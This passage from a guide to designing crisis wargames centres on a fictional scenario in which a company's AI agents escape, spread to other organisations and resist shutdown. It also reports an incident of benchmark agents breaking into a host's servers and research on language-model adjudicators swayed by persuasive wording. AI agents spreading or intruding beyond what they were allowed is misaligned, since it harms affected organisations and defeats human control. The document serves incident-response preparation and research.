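| What removes their access | Penhallow can switch off its agent service, but only for all 900 customers at once, including two hospitals that order medicines through it. Nobody knows whether the agents outside need the service. No more agents can leave Penhallow's systems. | They do need it. Switching it off stops them all within an hour. They start again when it comes back on, unless somebody has deleted them. Disconnecting one organisation's machines stops the agents there 80% of the time. |
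| What Blue knows, and how reliably | Both callers are genuine, because Penhallow rang them back. The hosting firm thinks it has about 40 agents but is guessing. Nothing suggests that an employee helped. | There are about 400 agents in all. No employee helped. |
| Whether a person is directing the agents | *Informed version:* the head of security reports that nobody is, and is certain. *Uninformed version:* the head of security reports that the check will not finish until the afternoon. | Nobody is, in both versions. |
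| Time elapsed | The hosting firm noticed the agents at 7.40 this morning. Nobody knows when they arrived. | They arrived at ten on Sunday night, 36 hours ago. |
| Harm so far | Slow service for the hosting firm's other customers. No reports of lost data or injuries. | The agents have used computing time worth £60,000. If they are still at the payroll company at six this evening, 3,000 people will be paid late. |
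| Backups | Penhallow's plan allows six hours to restart the service. Customers would lose whatever their agents were working on. | The restart works but takes nine hours. |
| Legal authority | Only the chief executive can switch off the service. Contracts allow this without notice in an emergency. Penhallow has no right to touch machines it does not own. | The university will not delete anything until it has taken legal advice. |
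| What the agents have left | Unknown. | They can spread to one more organisation by evening if nobody stops them. |

The two versions share the same hidden truth. If a person really were directing the agents in only one of them, Red would have to play differently, and the designers could not tell whether Blue was reacting to its information or to Red. The head of security also reads out a report in both versions. Otherwise the informed group might act more boldly simply because its head of security seemed to have the situation under control.

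The designers chose to let the group switch the service off only for everybody at once. Weuve and colleagues consider a scenario artificially constrained when it removes realistic options for reasons unrelated to the game's objectives. This restriction is defensible because the board wants to know when the group would cut off paying customers, and a switch that affected only the rogue agents would let the group avoid that decision. If Penhallow's real service has such a switch, though, the designers will have to make it fail and should expect an argument.

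Blue should have some way to discover the hidden facts. The control team might decide, for instance, that the payroll company checks its machines if Penhallow issues a public warning or asks the hosting firm who else could be affected. Curry describes a fair use of hidden facts in a 2025 game about a war between North and South Korea. The opening briefing told South Korea and its allies about earlier North Korean attacks that had flooded networks with traffic, and during play North Korea hinted that it could do little else. The allies prepared for more attacks of that kind. North Korea then activated malicious software that was already inside South Korean and Japanese military servers, and gained a short-term advantage in combat. The surprise was fair because the allies could have found the software with a deliberate search and a good roll of the dice, but they didn't look. The game also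 shows how strongly a few lines of background can steer a group, so designers who don't intend to mislead Blue should check the public column for details that might do so.

### Details that change decisions

Some details on a sheet affect players' decisions, while others only make the story more vivid. Designers can test a detail by changing it and asking whether a sensible player might then decide differently. Moving the agents' arrival from Sunday to Monday could alter the lawyer's advice, but changing the hosting firm's name could not. A few vivid details do no harm, but they take time to read, and Weuve and colleagues warn that overly specific information can draw players towards an action that might be wrong in reality.

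The right level of detail also depends on who is playing. A game that trains specialists to defend a network should distinguish between kinds of attack. Peck (2016) points out in *What's the Best Way to Wargame Cyberwarfare?* that generals and admirals playing through an invasion of South Korea do not need that distinction.

The US Naval War College's 2017 game, which examined when a cyber attack becomes a national security incident, offers some evidence about which details matter. In *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer describe how about 125 players from companies, local government and federal agencies faced 66 planned attacks over two days. The attacks hit 14 sectors of a fictional country modelled on the United States. On the first day the attacker was a state that wanted an end to an oil embargo, and on the second it was an extremist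 group that needed money. The designers sorted the attacks by effect into four levels: virtual, physical damage, loss of life and nuclear. Most injects were what a company's own staff would report. For example, the communications company learned of fires at its cellular sites and of customers with poor service or no data access.

Deaths affected what players considered a national security incident less than one might expect. Attacks on the energy company killed four people on each day, while attacks on the chemical company killed six on the first day and four on the second. Yet when a survey asked which sectors had suffered a national security incident, players picked energy more often than chemicals, by 7 percentage points on the first day and 12 on the second, explaining that every other industry needs power. Only 7 to 8% of respondents counted the attacks that closed the banks and the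 stock market as national security incidents. So a starting state should include what else stops working when a system does, which is why Penhallow's sheet mentions the two hospitals. They may well influence the chief executive more than the other 898 customers do.

The separability condition seems to have failed in the same game. On the first day, an attack on a nuclear plant's systems caused fallout, and the nuclear sector was among those that players picked most often. On the second day, the attack affected a device in a truck carrying nuclear waste outside the plant, and only two respondents thought the sector had suffered a national security incident. The designers had classed both effects as nuclear. Schneider and colleagues suggest that an attack on a nuclear plant carries more emotional weight. They also note that it was unclear whether the second attacker had meant to cause a nuclear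 incident, and that many players may have overlooked the inject because it came late in the day. If the unclear intent explains the difference, the category was too coarse, and players needed to know what the attacker seemed to be trying to do.

The designers also told all the players the attacker's identity, which the organisers of Robot Insurgency withheld. Naming the attacker kept the game unclassified and let players concentrate on their response. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks are seldom so clear, and that players with less to find out probably made fewer requests for information than they would in reality. Penhallow's informed group could likewise make fewer calls to the university because it has less to ask. The board wants to know whom the group would tell, so the observers should count calls that give a warning separately from calls that seek information.

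### Cyber points, capability cards and secrecy

Designers of cyber wargames use several kinds of shorthand for what an adversary can do. The British military's Rapid Campaign Analysis Tool gives each side a number of cyber points to spend. In Curry's example, reconnaissance takes one point and disabling the enemy's air defence radar takes three. Points are quick to explain and play, but they encourage players to think of an attack as something they buy.

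Curry, who teaches cyber security and wargaming at Bath Spa University, prefers capability cards. A card sets out:

- the political or legal conditions for using the capability
- the risk of escalation
- where it operates from
- how it gains access
- its intended effect
- how likely it is to stay unnoticed
- whether it survives discovery
- how long it lasts
- whom else it might harm
- a comparable real case

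A player holding such a card has to weigh a useful effect against risks such as hitting a neutral country. An aftermath game can use every entry except the one on how the capability gains access, because that is the intrusion route.

Peter Perla, who co-wrote *Wargame Pathologies*, suggested something simpler to Peck. The player holds a card that names only an effect, such as making it harder for the enemy to issue orders. When the player uses it, the control team decides what happens. The effect may be larger or smaller than the player hoped, or the opponent may have noticed the attack and be able to cancel it or turn it against the player. Peck calls this a "black box" approach and compares it to how wargames treat jamming, where players just learn that their radios have stopped working.

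Points are probably good enough when cyber attacks are a minor part of a larger war. Capability cards are worth the extra effort when the designers want to study the trade-offs. In Penhallow's game, Blue needs neither, though Red could use two or three of Perla's cards for whatever the agents do next.

Filling in the cards is harder than designing them. In the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021), Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter explain that knowledge about cyber weapons is scattered among people with good reasons not to share it. Security firms hold detailed data about attacks on their clients, the US military keeps its own data in separate secret programmes, and some people make a living selling what they know. Wargame designers can look up a missile's range, but they have no agreed figures for what a piece of malware will do.

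Kollars and Schechter describe the consequences for the whole game. Designers may cut out the connection between systems that would have mattered most. Players distrust the numbers. Each expert knows one part of the field and uses its jargon, so the control team may either have specialists it never needs or have to invent data on the spot. Even an accurate picture of a whole sector may not last, a problem they compare to a naval game in which the sea might freeze for three hours and then dry up. The financial sector, for example, moved rapidly to cloud computing between the Naval War College's 2017 game and its successor in 2019.

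They advise designers to simplify openly, telling players what has been assumed and how the control team will rule. They have also seen designers succeed with what they call "cyber widgets", approximations that a novice can grasp quickly and an expert finds convincing enough not to dispute. Curry adds that specialists usually know whether a given attack is possible, and that the real secret is whether a particular country has it ready and would use it. A designer can therefore stipulate that the adversary in the game has the capability without revealing anything about a real adversary.

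Skipping the intrusion avoids the need for many of these secrets. Penhallow's designers will still have to ask or guess how quickly the university could clean its machines, because that is also private.

### Where the values come from

Designers should start with records of real incidents when they set the harm, duration and recovery in a scenario. These records help correct the habit of assuming that attackers get what they want. When Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015, about 230,000 people lost electricity for several hours. According to Curry, later analysis showed that the attackers had also tried to injure operators and destroy equipment, but a simple programming mistake prevented it. A scenario based on the attackers' intentions would have been far worse than the actual event. The most serious AI incidents that people worry about have not happened, so there are no records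 of them. Designers can go beyond the record if they mark which values they have invented.

Starting conditions can also come from tests of real systems. Fox, McCollum and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Wargaming*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, propose combining discussion exercises with hands-on technical ones, so that the business consequences in a scenario reflect the systems an organisation runs. A small company can do a modest version of this. Penhallow's plan allows six hours for a restart, but one that its engineers timed on a test system took nine. The designers put six hours in the public column and nine in the hidden column, because the crisis group would be relying on the plan.

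Frameworks for AI incidents help designers choose which fields to include more than they help fill them in. Stix and colleagues plot twelve loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, but they use economic impact as a stand-in for both and draw the axes on arbitrary scales. Their categories range from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which is costly to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and could mean human extinction. Penhallow's incident is a deviation, because its chief executive can stop the agents within an hour. Gruetzemacher's framework covers catastrophes, and its most extreme measures include shutting down power supplies. If a designer borrowed those measures, a software company's lawyer would have to make decisions that belong to a government.

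### Objections to white-carding

The US military often uses a note card to represent a cyberattack in training. In C4ISRNET's *Why note cards can't simulate a cyberattack*, Jennifer McArdle, then a fellow at a Washington defence think tank, objects that soldiers who train this way never experience the effects of an attack. She accepts that a live attack during training could spread and do lasting damage, and would prefer a synthetic environment in which cyber specialists and other troops train together.

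Players who read a card also learn immediately that something is wrong, whereas the victims of a real attack may spend hours wondering whether they have a faulty cable. This is a serious defect when training people whose job is to notice such problems. It matters much less for Penhallow's crisis group, which would probably hear about a real incident by phone. The 2017 game does suggest that experiencing a failure differs from reading about one. On the second day, the game's own network worked badly, and players sent fewer messages and talked more in person. Organisers who want some of that effect can switch off the players' email for an hour, provided they do it in every session they intend to compare.

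Security testers use white cards too. SpecterOps' guide *White Card Tracking* explains that a client may issue one to save time, as game designers do, or because a system is too fragile to attack. The test then begins as if the break-in had succeeded, which testers call "assumed breach". An Air University review of a book on cyber wargaming describes two games, Netwar and Island Intercept, whose designers admitted that their cyber operations might not be perfectly realistic, but emphasised effects because they wanted to capture how people make decisions.

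A more worrying objection is that white-carding makes cyberattacks seem too easy and too certain. INFORMS (2018), a professional society for operations researchers, published a comparison between cyber weapons and artillery. A cyber weapon often stops working after its first use and its effects are highly uncertain, whereas a shell works just as well however many have already been fired, and physics determines where it lands. Curry found that some players imagined cyber weapons sitting in a digital warehouse, ready for war, and recommends correcting this in the review after play.

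In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargame study with 580 players, overconfidence in their own cyber capabilities encouraged players to run more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's forces. This was a greater danger than fear of cyber weaknesses, which gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A control team that guarantees cyber effects could create the same false confidence and aggression, then report the aggression as a finding.

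An aftermath game has to make its opening event certain, since that event is the premise, but the adversary's success can be partial. Penhallow's agents failed at a fourth organisation and cannot read personal data. Most starting states would be more believable with one or two such failures. Anything either side attempts after ten o'clock should also be able to fail.

### When players dispute the premise

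Some players will object that the incident could never happen. At Penhallow, the head of security will probably raise this objection, because the premise implies that the security team missed something.

The Department of War advises facilitators to have real-world parallels ready. When engineers insist that their system is invulnerable, it suggests opening with "What would happen if…" instead of announcing that an attack is destroying it. Both suggestions work in an aftermath game. The department also wants the attacking team to be ready to explain the specifics of an attack. That is sensible when the exercise is meant to find weaknesses, but it is a mistake in an aftermath game. A facilitator who invents a route into the system to satisfy a sceptic gives the sceptic something new to argue with, and gives the group a fact that is not on the sheet and that no other group has.

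A prepared answer is safer. The Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview* gives facilitators a script to read aloud and guidance on common questions, so that players in different sessions have much the same experience. Penhallow's facilitator could reply that investigators are looking into how the agents got out and will not report today. If the objection continues, the facilitator can write it on a whiteboard, which the Department of War calls a "parking lot", and return to it after play.

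Some objections are correct. The head of communications might point out, for example, that Penhallow has no way to reach all its customers within an hour. A colleague could have caught that mistake a week earlier, so someone from each player's department who isn't playing should read the sheet in advance. If an error surfaces during play, the control team has to decide whether to correct it, and should record the decision, because a correction gives this group a different starting state from the others.

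The designers of the 2017 game tried to prevent disputes by removing effects that were highly unlikely in a given sector. They kept loss of life in only five of the 14 sectors and nuclear effects in one. This probably helped players take the remaining effects seriously, but it also meant that the game could not show how a dam operator or a bank would respond to deaths that nobody had thought likely.

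Weuve and colleagues think resistance from players is often a symptom of poor communication with the staff, so the invitation should explain that the game will assume an incident and why. Facilitators still should not suppress every doubt. A player who asks whether the caller from the university is genuine is doing what a real crisis group should do, and the answer is on the sheet. A player who argues that no agent could ever leave Penhallow's systems is disputing the premise, and facilitators can note that argument on the whiteboard for later. If a whole group spends its first twenty minutes on it, the observers should record that, because the same people might spend the start of a real incident the same way.

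## Deciding what happens after each move

Once the players accept the premise and make a decision, the control team must say what happens next. Suppose Penhallow's crisis group asks the university to take the affected machines offline. The university might agree or stall, and disconnecting the machines might not stop the agents. Control teams have several established ways to settle such outcomes, which differ in who decides and how much a reader can check afterwards.

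### Rules, judgement and argument

In rigid adjudication, the organisers write the rules before play. The adjudicator looks up each order in a table and often rolls a die to settle the result. The Prussian games of the 1820s worked like this, with tables for what a cannon would do to a line of infantry. The record is easy to keep, because anyone who has the order, the rule and the roll can check the ruling. Finding numbers for the table is difficult. The wargame designer Mouat (2025) classes cyber, politics and morale as unmeasurable, and no table gives the odds that a university's lawyer will return a call by noon. Fixed rules also don't cover actions the organisers didn't anticipate.

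Rules work best when there is evidence to base them on. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, a recent US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants. Its organisers made computer models central to adjudication because the game's objectives required accurate combat outcomes.

Free adjudication replaces the table with experts, who read the players' plans, argue about them and announce a result. By the 1870s, many umpires had moved to this method because the rules were too slow, according to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026). War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes a critic of the method from that period who complained that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

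The Naval War College has relied on experts for its major analytic games. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication there, describes the work in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022). With two moves a day, the adjudicators have about two hours for each. In one game, Global 14B, they received an average of 683 orders per move, and sorting orders can take a third of the time. Pellegrino points out that experts also apply rules, but keep them in their heads, and the rules vary with each expert's career. Players who are experts themselves often think the adjudicators have got it wrong, and some stop taking the game seriously. Under such time pressure, a control team may record its decisions but not its reasons.

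Semi-rigid adjudication is a compromise in which a rule supplies the first answer and the lead adjudicator may change it. Halsey Alfa, a Naval War College research programme, uses tables drawn from real operations, exercises and intelligence. The tables handle missiles reasonably well, but Craig Koerner of the programme told the same forum that nobody knows how to model an overloaded headquarters that fails to notice a vulnerable unit. When the adjudicator changes a result, the record should contain the rule's answer, the change and the reason. In Epstein's summary, Weuve and colleagues use "hand wave" for events that break the game's rules because umpires have lost track of their own assumptions.

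In a matrix game, a player says what they are trying to do and why it should work, and the others say why it shouldn't. Somebody turns the arguments into odds, and a die roll determines the outcome. In Mouat's preferred version for professional games, everyone writes down odds separately and reveals them together. If there are fewer than about twenty people, the group uses the median, and the organisers record how far apart the estimates were. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research centre that designs games for the US military, recommends argument-based games for new topics on which nobody has the data for a model. These games work poorly with large groups, or when one side submits a detailed plan and the other a vague one. Articulate players also have an advantage that may have little to do with their plans.

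### When the second turn arrives regardless

Some organisers avoid rulings by writing every event in advance, as RAND did for the second turn of Robot Insurgency. They record the players' decisions, but those decisions don't affect what happens. Nobody can accuse the umpire of bias, and groups are easier to compare because they all face the same events. Players' reactions still show what worries them, what they lack and whom they would call.

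Such a game cannot test the players' response. If the agents are certain to spread whatever the players do, shutting down every data centre has the same result as doing nothing. Players who chose well may even conclude that they chose badly. For example, Penhallow's group could switch off its service at five past ten, which according to the starting-state sheet stops every agent within an hour, and then open an envelope and read that the agents have reached two more organisations.

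Organisers can improve the game with little extra work by writing two or three versions of the second turn and using the players' first decision to choose between them. The players' choices then affect what happens next, and the organisers can still compare groups that took the same path. A more responsive game needs an adjudicator.

### Downes-Martin's argument

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual methods become unreliable when a game deals with a novel problem, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, or when it is meant to explore a situation instead of teaching a familiar one. The article gives two main causes: organisers treat adjudicators, who are really "dominant players", as impartial controllers, and they design the game so that the players' decisions are its main output.

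Novelty matters because it makes an adjudicator's rulings harder to check. In a game about a well-understood kind of battle, players know the records and can see when a ruling contradicts them. When there are no records, the adjudicator relies on their own theory of how the world works. If the person ruling on Penhallow's game believes that universities are slow and hosting firms are helpful, Blue will find them so in the game, whether or not the belief is accurate. Downes-Martin's remedy, as Epstein reports it, is to treat adjudicators as players and analyse their behaviour in the same way. For Penhallow this means putting an observer in the control room as well as the crisis room.

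This is the basis for the objection to treating decisions as the game's output. A decision depends on what the players believed, and in a novel scenario the adjudicator made up some of that. The players' reasons are more likely to carry over to a real incident with different details. Penhallow's board would learn very little from "We switched off at eleven," but "We switched off because we could warn two hospitals about an outage, but couldn't warn people we hadn't found" would still be useful if the next incident involved a bank.

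A count of players' decisions can easily mislead. At the 2022 forum, the political scientist Reid Pauly described a Cold War game that was one of the rare exceptions among those he studied, in that players used nuclear weapons. The team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, but never got to decide whether to order it. A count would still record a decision to use nuclear weapons, even though drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. An audience member suggested that the strike might have come from the game's mechanics, and that the control team should have asked the players whether they wanted to go ahead.

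Later speakers at the college agreed with part of Downes-Martin's position. Pellegrino said that if you concentrate on the adjudicated result instead of the players' decisions, you've "got your eye on the wrong ball." Downes-Martin also wants the reasons behind those decisions. The forum's summary comes closer to that view, placing a game's real power in the players' deliberations and the range of outcomes they identify.

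Sepinsky goes further in reply, arguing that better combat models would hardly improve a game's accuracy. In Sepinsky's view, people predict their own future decisions so badly, even when they are the real decision-makers, that this error far outweighs any error in the rulings. Sepinsky gave no data for this claim, and it seems more plausible for one move than for a whole game. Blue's second decision responds to the ruling on its first, so if that ruling was eccentric, every later decision responds to a situation that was unlikely to arise.

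The college's remedies are modest and sensible. Pellegrino wants organisers to choose an adjudication method as deliberately as they choose players, and to tell players the rules so that they fight each other rather than the adjudicators. Adjudicators can also ask players what they intended and how they read the other side, either on the move sheet or in a short survey after each move. In OR/MS Today's *Wargaming Cybersecurity* (2018), Downes-Martin suggests recording the adjudicators' reasons alongside the players', then checking how much the results depend on uncertain values.

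More computing is less certain to help. Naval War College writers argue in War on the Rocks that algorithms and data-driven models would not necessarily produce more valid results, though the college used a good deal of modelling in Global 21. These positions are compatible because a model of missile fire can draw on tests, whereas a model of how a company's lawyer responds to runaway software would mostly reflect its programmer's guesses. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, adds that even in land combat, an adjudicator cannot learn from counting losses whether a commander has understood what the enemy is trying to achieve. Turnitsa favours digital tools for the calculations and a human staff to interpret the results.

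### The umpire at Midway

The best-known case of a dominant umpire comes from the Japanese navy's games before its 1942 attack on Midway. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the US Navy's official overview, describes the episode in one sentence. The Japanese officer playing the American side did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, with results very close to the real battle. The umpire ruled those actions "impossible", and the Japanese side got its lost ships back.

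Restoring the ships may have been reasonable. Officers need a fleet to rehearse the rest of an operation, and restoring one does no harm if somebody records how the ships were sunk and the planners address it. Ruling the American move impossible is harder to defend, because it removed the most important possibility from the game. According to the overview, Admiral Yamamoto also refused to consider that his plan might be compromised. American carriers would have had little reason to wait in ambush near Midway unless the plan had leaked, so the umpire may have been enforcing an assumption that the game was supposed to examine.

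The overview doesn't support the claim, often implied in retellings, that an honest umpire would have saved the Japanese fleet. It also attributes the defeat to poor reconnaissance and a highly complex plan that kept Yamamoto's main force out of the fighting, and it gives no evidence that the planners would have listened to a different ruling. One game's resemblance to one battle is also weak evidence that the game could predict battles.

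Vivid stories about Midway deserve some caution. Wargame Space (2014) recounts how readers accepted the Japanese naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida's claim that Japan's carriers were minutes from launching their own strike when American dive bombers hit them. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully later checked the claim against evidence beyond survivors' memories. Fuchida was describing the battle, not the games, but the account of the umpire's ruling needs the same kind of checking. The most useful document would be a note from the time explaining why the umpire thought the American move was impossible.

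### Intelligence Rising

Unlike Midway's umpire, who could reason about existing ships and aircraft, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the development of AI, have to rule on technologies that do not exist yet. The game's briefing for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, has each team act as a state or a technology company (the United States, China, Tencent or Alphabet). In each round, teams take actions and negotiate. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the players around a table scattered with cards and dice. The game combines the facilitators' judgment of what a proposed action could achieve with the structure and luck that the cards and dice supply.

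Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game so that decision-makers could stress-test their assumptions about AI. It now has five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An exploratory game like this could hardly use rigid rules for everything, because to write a table covering every treaty a team might propose, the designers would already need to know the outcomes the game is meant to explore.

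This freedom makes it harder to draw conclusions from the games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years, including that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risk. But a facilitator who expects races to end badly will tend to make trouble for teams that race, and will then remember that racing ended badly. Players' repeated choices are better evidence than the consequences because the players made those choices themselves, though in a world the facilitators had described. Axios therefore overstates the evidence when it writes that the project "validates" alarm about runaway competition.

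The lessons may still be right. The facilitators have watched far more of these games than anyone else, and may well have noticed something true about how people behave in them. To separate those observations from the facilitators' own expectations, a reader would need to know what odds they gave to cooperation and racing, and whether the lessons hold under different odds.

### One turn at Penhallow

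Penhallow's designers choose a semi-rigid method. Before play, they ask the specialists who checked the starting state to put odds on the dozen moves Blue is most likely to make. The lowest and highest estimates set the declared range for each step, and the adjudicator uses the midpoint by default. The adjudicator must give a reason for using a different number, and needs the lead organiser's agreement to go outside the range. OR/MS Today reports a similar but larger-scale proposal, made by a US Air Force officer in 2018, for a catalogue of cyber actions and their likely effects.

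The first turn runs from ten o'clock until two. Blue decides to keep the paid service running. It asks the hosting firm and the university to disconnect the affected machines, and it cancels every login that Penhallow's agents hold for other companies' systems. It also asks Tolverne, a fictional rival with a good security team, to help find where else the agents are running.

The adjudicator splits each request into steps that could fail separately. For each step, the adjudicator rolls two ten-sided dice to get a number from 1 to 100. The step succeeds if the number is no higher than its percentage chance of success.

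| Step | Declared range | Odds used | Reason for the odds | Roll | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the hosting firm's machines stops the agents there | Fixed | 80% | From the starting state | 34 | They stop |
| The university agrees to disconnect | 60–90% | 75% | It reported the problem itself, but is nervous about legal risk | 58 | It agrees |
| Disconnecting the university's machines stops the agents there | Fixed | 80% | From the starting state | 93 | Some keep running |
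| Penhallow cancels the logins | Certain | None | The logins are Penhallow's own | None | Done, and some customers complain |
| Cancelling them stops the agents spreading to another organisation | 40–80% | 60% | Specialists disagreed about how much the agents need them | 17 | It works, but Blue isn't told |
| Tolverne agrees to help by eleven | 70–90% | 80% | It is a competitor, but might be affected too | 22 | It agrees |
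| Tolverne finds the agents at the payroll company | 70–90% | 80% | Its team is good, but has little time | 65 | It finds them |
| The payroll company agrees to disconnect by two | 70–90% | 80% | It wants them gone, but has wages to pay today | 86 | It refuses until the wages have gone out |

The control team then tells Blue only what Blue would know at two o'clock. The hosting firm is clear of agents, but they are still on machines at the university and at a payroll company that nobody had thought about, which refuses to disconnect its machines. Blue does not know that the agents can no longer spread. It also cannot ask for the agents at the university to be deleted this afternoon, because the university's legal advice will take until tomorrow. As OR/MS Today points out, an action has to fit the time a turn represents. Much legal and diplomatic work takes longer than a four-hour turn allows.

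The last three rows show how much the adjudicator's numbers matter. All three steps have to succeed before the payroll company takes its machines offline. Each set of odds assumes that the previous steps have worked, so the adjudicator can multiply them:

- at 70% each, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%
- at 80% each, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%
- at 90% each, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

Most people would call both 70% and 90% "likely", but the plan as a whole probably fails at 70% and probably succeeds at 90%. The disconnection must also work, which has an 80% chance and lowers the totals to 27%, 41% and 58%. An adjudicator who gave the whole request a single number would very likely guess too high, because each part sounds easy. Rolling for each step also gives Blue the right information. If Tolverne refuses at eleven, Blue can ring somebody else, but if Tolverne searches and misses the payroll company, Blue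 may believe it has found everything.

A declared range also shows which rulings depended on the number the adjudicator chose within it. Of the five steps with a range, only the payroll company's refusal could have changed with a different choice. Its roll of 86 failed at 80% but would have succeeded at 90%, so the ruling is open to dispute, and the designers mark it for attention in the rulings log. Tolverne's search rolled 65, which succeeds anywhere in its range.

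### The rulings log and the second adjudicator

A rulings log is a running record of what the control team decided and why. The entry for the refusal would quote Blue's request and give the facts the adjudicator relied on, the range and odds, the roll, and what the control team told Blue. It would also list any fact the adjudicator had to invent, such as the payroll company's determination to finish paying wages. That fact now becomes part of the starting state for every later session, because another group might reach the payroll company by a different path.

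The log matters most when the board reads the findings. Suppose Blue switches off the service at a quarter past two, explaining that it cannot leave 3,000 people unpaid. The board wants to know when the group would switch off, and the answer depends partly on a disputed ruling. If the ruling had been that the payroll company disconnected its machines, Blue might have kept the service running all afternoon. After play, the facilitator should ask what the group would have done then. The question takes two minutes and draws out the reasoning that Downes-Martin thinks a game should produce.

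Some moves will not be on the list of a dozen, such as a request by Blue for the police to seize the university's machines. For these, two adjudicators separately write down odds before anybody rolls. If one says 20% and the other 70%, they look for the missing fact, as the specialists did with the starting state. They record both numbers as the range. If the other group makes the same move in the same circumstances, the adjudicators use the same odds.

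The designers also roll the dice for all the listed steps before the first session and use the same rolls for the informed and uninformed groups, so both have the same luck whenever they make the same move. Otherwise, a difference in luck could look like an effect of the information. The designers keep the dice and the hidden facts in the control room because ruling on moves in front of the players would reveal the agents' true position. They explain their rulings to everyone at the end.

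### Language models as adjudicators

All this takes time and people, which is the main argument for letting a language model do some of it. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and classifies games partly by how much creativity they allow players and adjudicators. A rigid game doesn't need a language model, because a spreadsheet can apply its rules. In open-ended games, players may do anything they can describe, so somebody has to interpret each move. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, reports that the software of the same name can respond to any move and introduce unexpected events.

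The Army War College has used a language model to help decide outcomes in a teaching game, Pacific Strategy, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The game has to work for 400 students in 24 seminars. Staff upload both teams' plans to the model, which identifies points where the plans collide and recommends an outcome. People decide the results of large battles, and the model then estimates the losses. Students get the main results at once and a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later. An article in War Room calls the results "universally positive", but staff who ran the game wrote it.

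The other attraction of using a model is that it could rule on the same move a hundred times overnight. According to an article in War on the Rocks, players' backgrounds and moods affect a game, and no budget would cover enough human-played games to account for every such variable. However, a model might not give the same ruling each time, and Epstein has measured how often its answer changes.

Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games. The scenario was a real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Epstein kept each action's existing roll of a 20-sided die and changed only the method for setting the target number it had to reach. In the semi-rigid version, a rule proposed a target and a language model could adjust it. In the free version, the model chose the target. Epstein then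 reran the same models on the same actions.

| Share of outcomes that changed when the same model ruled again | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Under free adjudication, about one outcome in seven changed between success and failure simply because the same model ruled a second time. Replacing one company's model with the other's raised that share by only about three percentage points, and with nine games even that difference is uncertain. An organiser's time is therefore better spent on the rules than on choosing a model.

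Most of these changes didn't show up in the totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 the other way, so the number of successes rose by only 8. Checking whether a model seems too generous overall would therefore miss the problem. Epstein also checked whether the changes affected the original exercise's conclusions. A finding that depended on 15 rulings changed every time a model ruled again, while one that depended on 190 changed in only one of the repeat runs, and in only one of that run's nine games. Penhallow's game will have perhaps thirty rulings in all, so its findings will be fragile, like the one that depended on 15.

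Epstein had no human adjudicators for comparison and no correct answers to check rulings against, so the experiment cannot show that people are more consistent than models, or that a consistent ruling is a good one. A table that always gives the university a 5% chance of answering the phone is perfectly consistent, even if that estimate is wrong.

The models were also poor at signalling doubt. The four models on Epstein's panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Disagreement among them didn't help either, because rulings on which they were far apart were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's than those on which they nearly agreed. This is a reason to ask a model for odds and compare them with a range set beforehand, instead of asking how confident it is.

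Persuasive wording can also lead models to rule wrongly. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested them as referees of a horror role-playing game, using the kind of persuasive wording that players use. On average, the models ruled wrongly 8 to 10% of the time, depending on the setting, and the differences between models were much larger than that. Wrong rulings are easy to identify in that game because it has written rules. In a crisis game without them, a model might give an articulate chief executive better odds than a less articulate head of security, and nothing in the log would look unusual.

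The Army War College's staff had to correct facts that the model had made up. They had also given it no criteria for picking a winner, so it used its own, which were how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness and how well it used allies. These criteria were reasonable and happened to match the curriculum. But the model, the dominant player in Downes-Martin's terms, had chosen the rules, and the staff learned what they were only afterwards.

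In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the Australian practitioner James Moorhouse accepts that AI often drafts a decent ruling. But he argues that when a senior player objects in front of everyone, someone with the standing to decide has to make the ruling and defend it. He also warns that checking becomes harder, because a model produces much more text and all of it sounds right.

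Penhallow's designers use a language model as a second adjudicator for moves that are not on their list. The model receives the starting-state sheet and a plain summary of what Blue wants to do, without the chief executive's persuasive language. It must list the steps the move requires and give odds for each. The human adjudicator writes down odds before looking at the model's, and the log records both, along with the exact model version and its instructions. If the head of security asks why the police would not seize the university's machines, the human adjudicator answers.

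## Playing the adversary

Adjudicators decide whether Blue's moves work, and the people playing Red decide what the adversary does. In Penhallow's game, Red must decide how 400 agents behave while the crisis group is on the phone. If Red chooses badly, the group will spend its afternoon fighting an opponent that could never exist, and the board will learn only how the group copes with such an opponent.

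### What would make Red's behaviour valid

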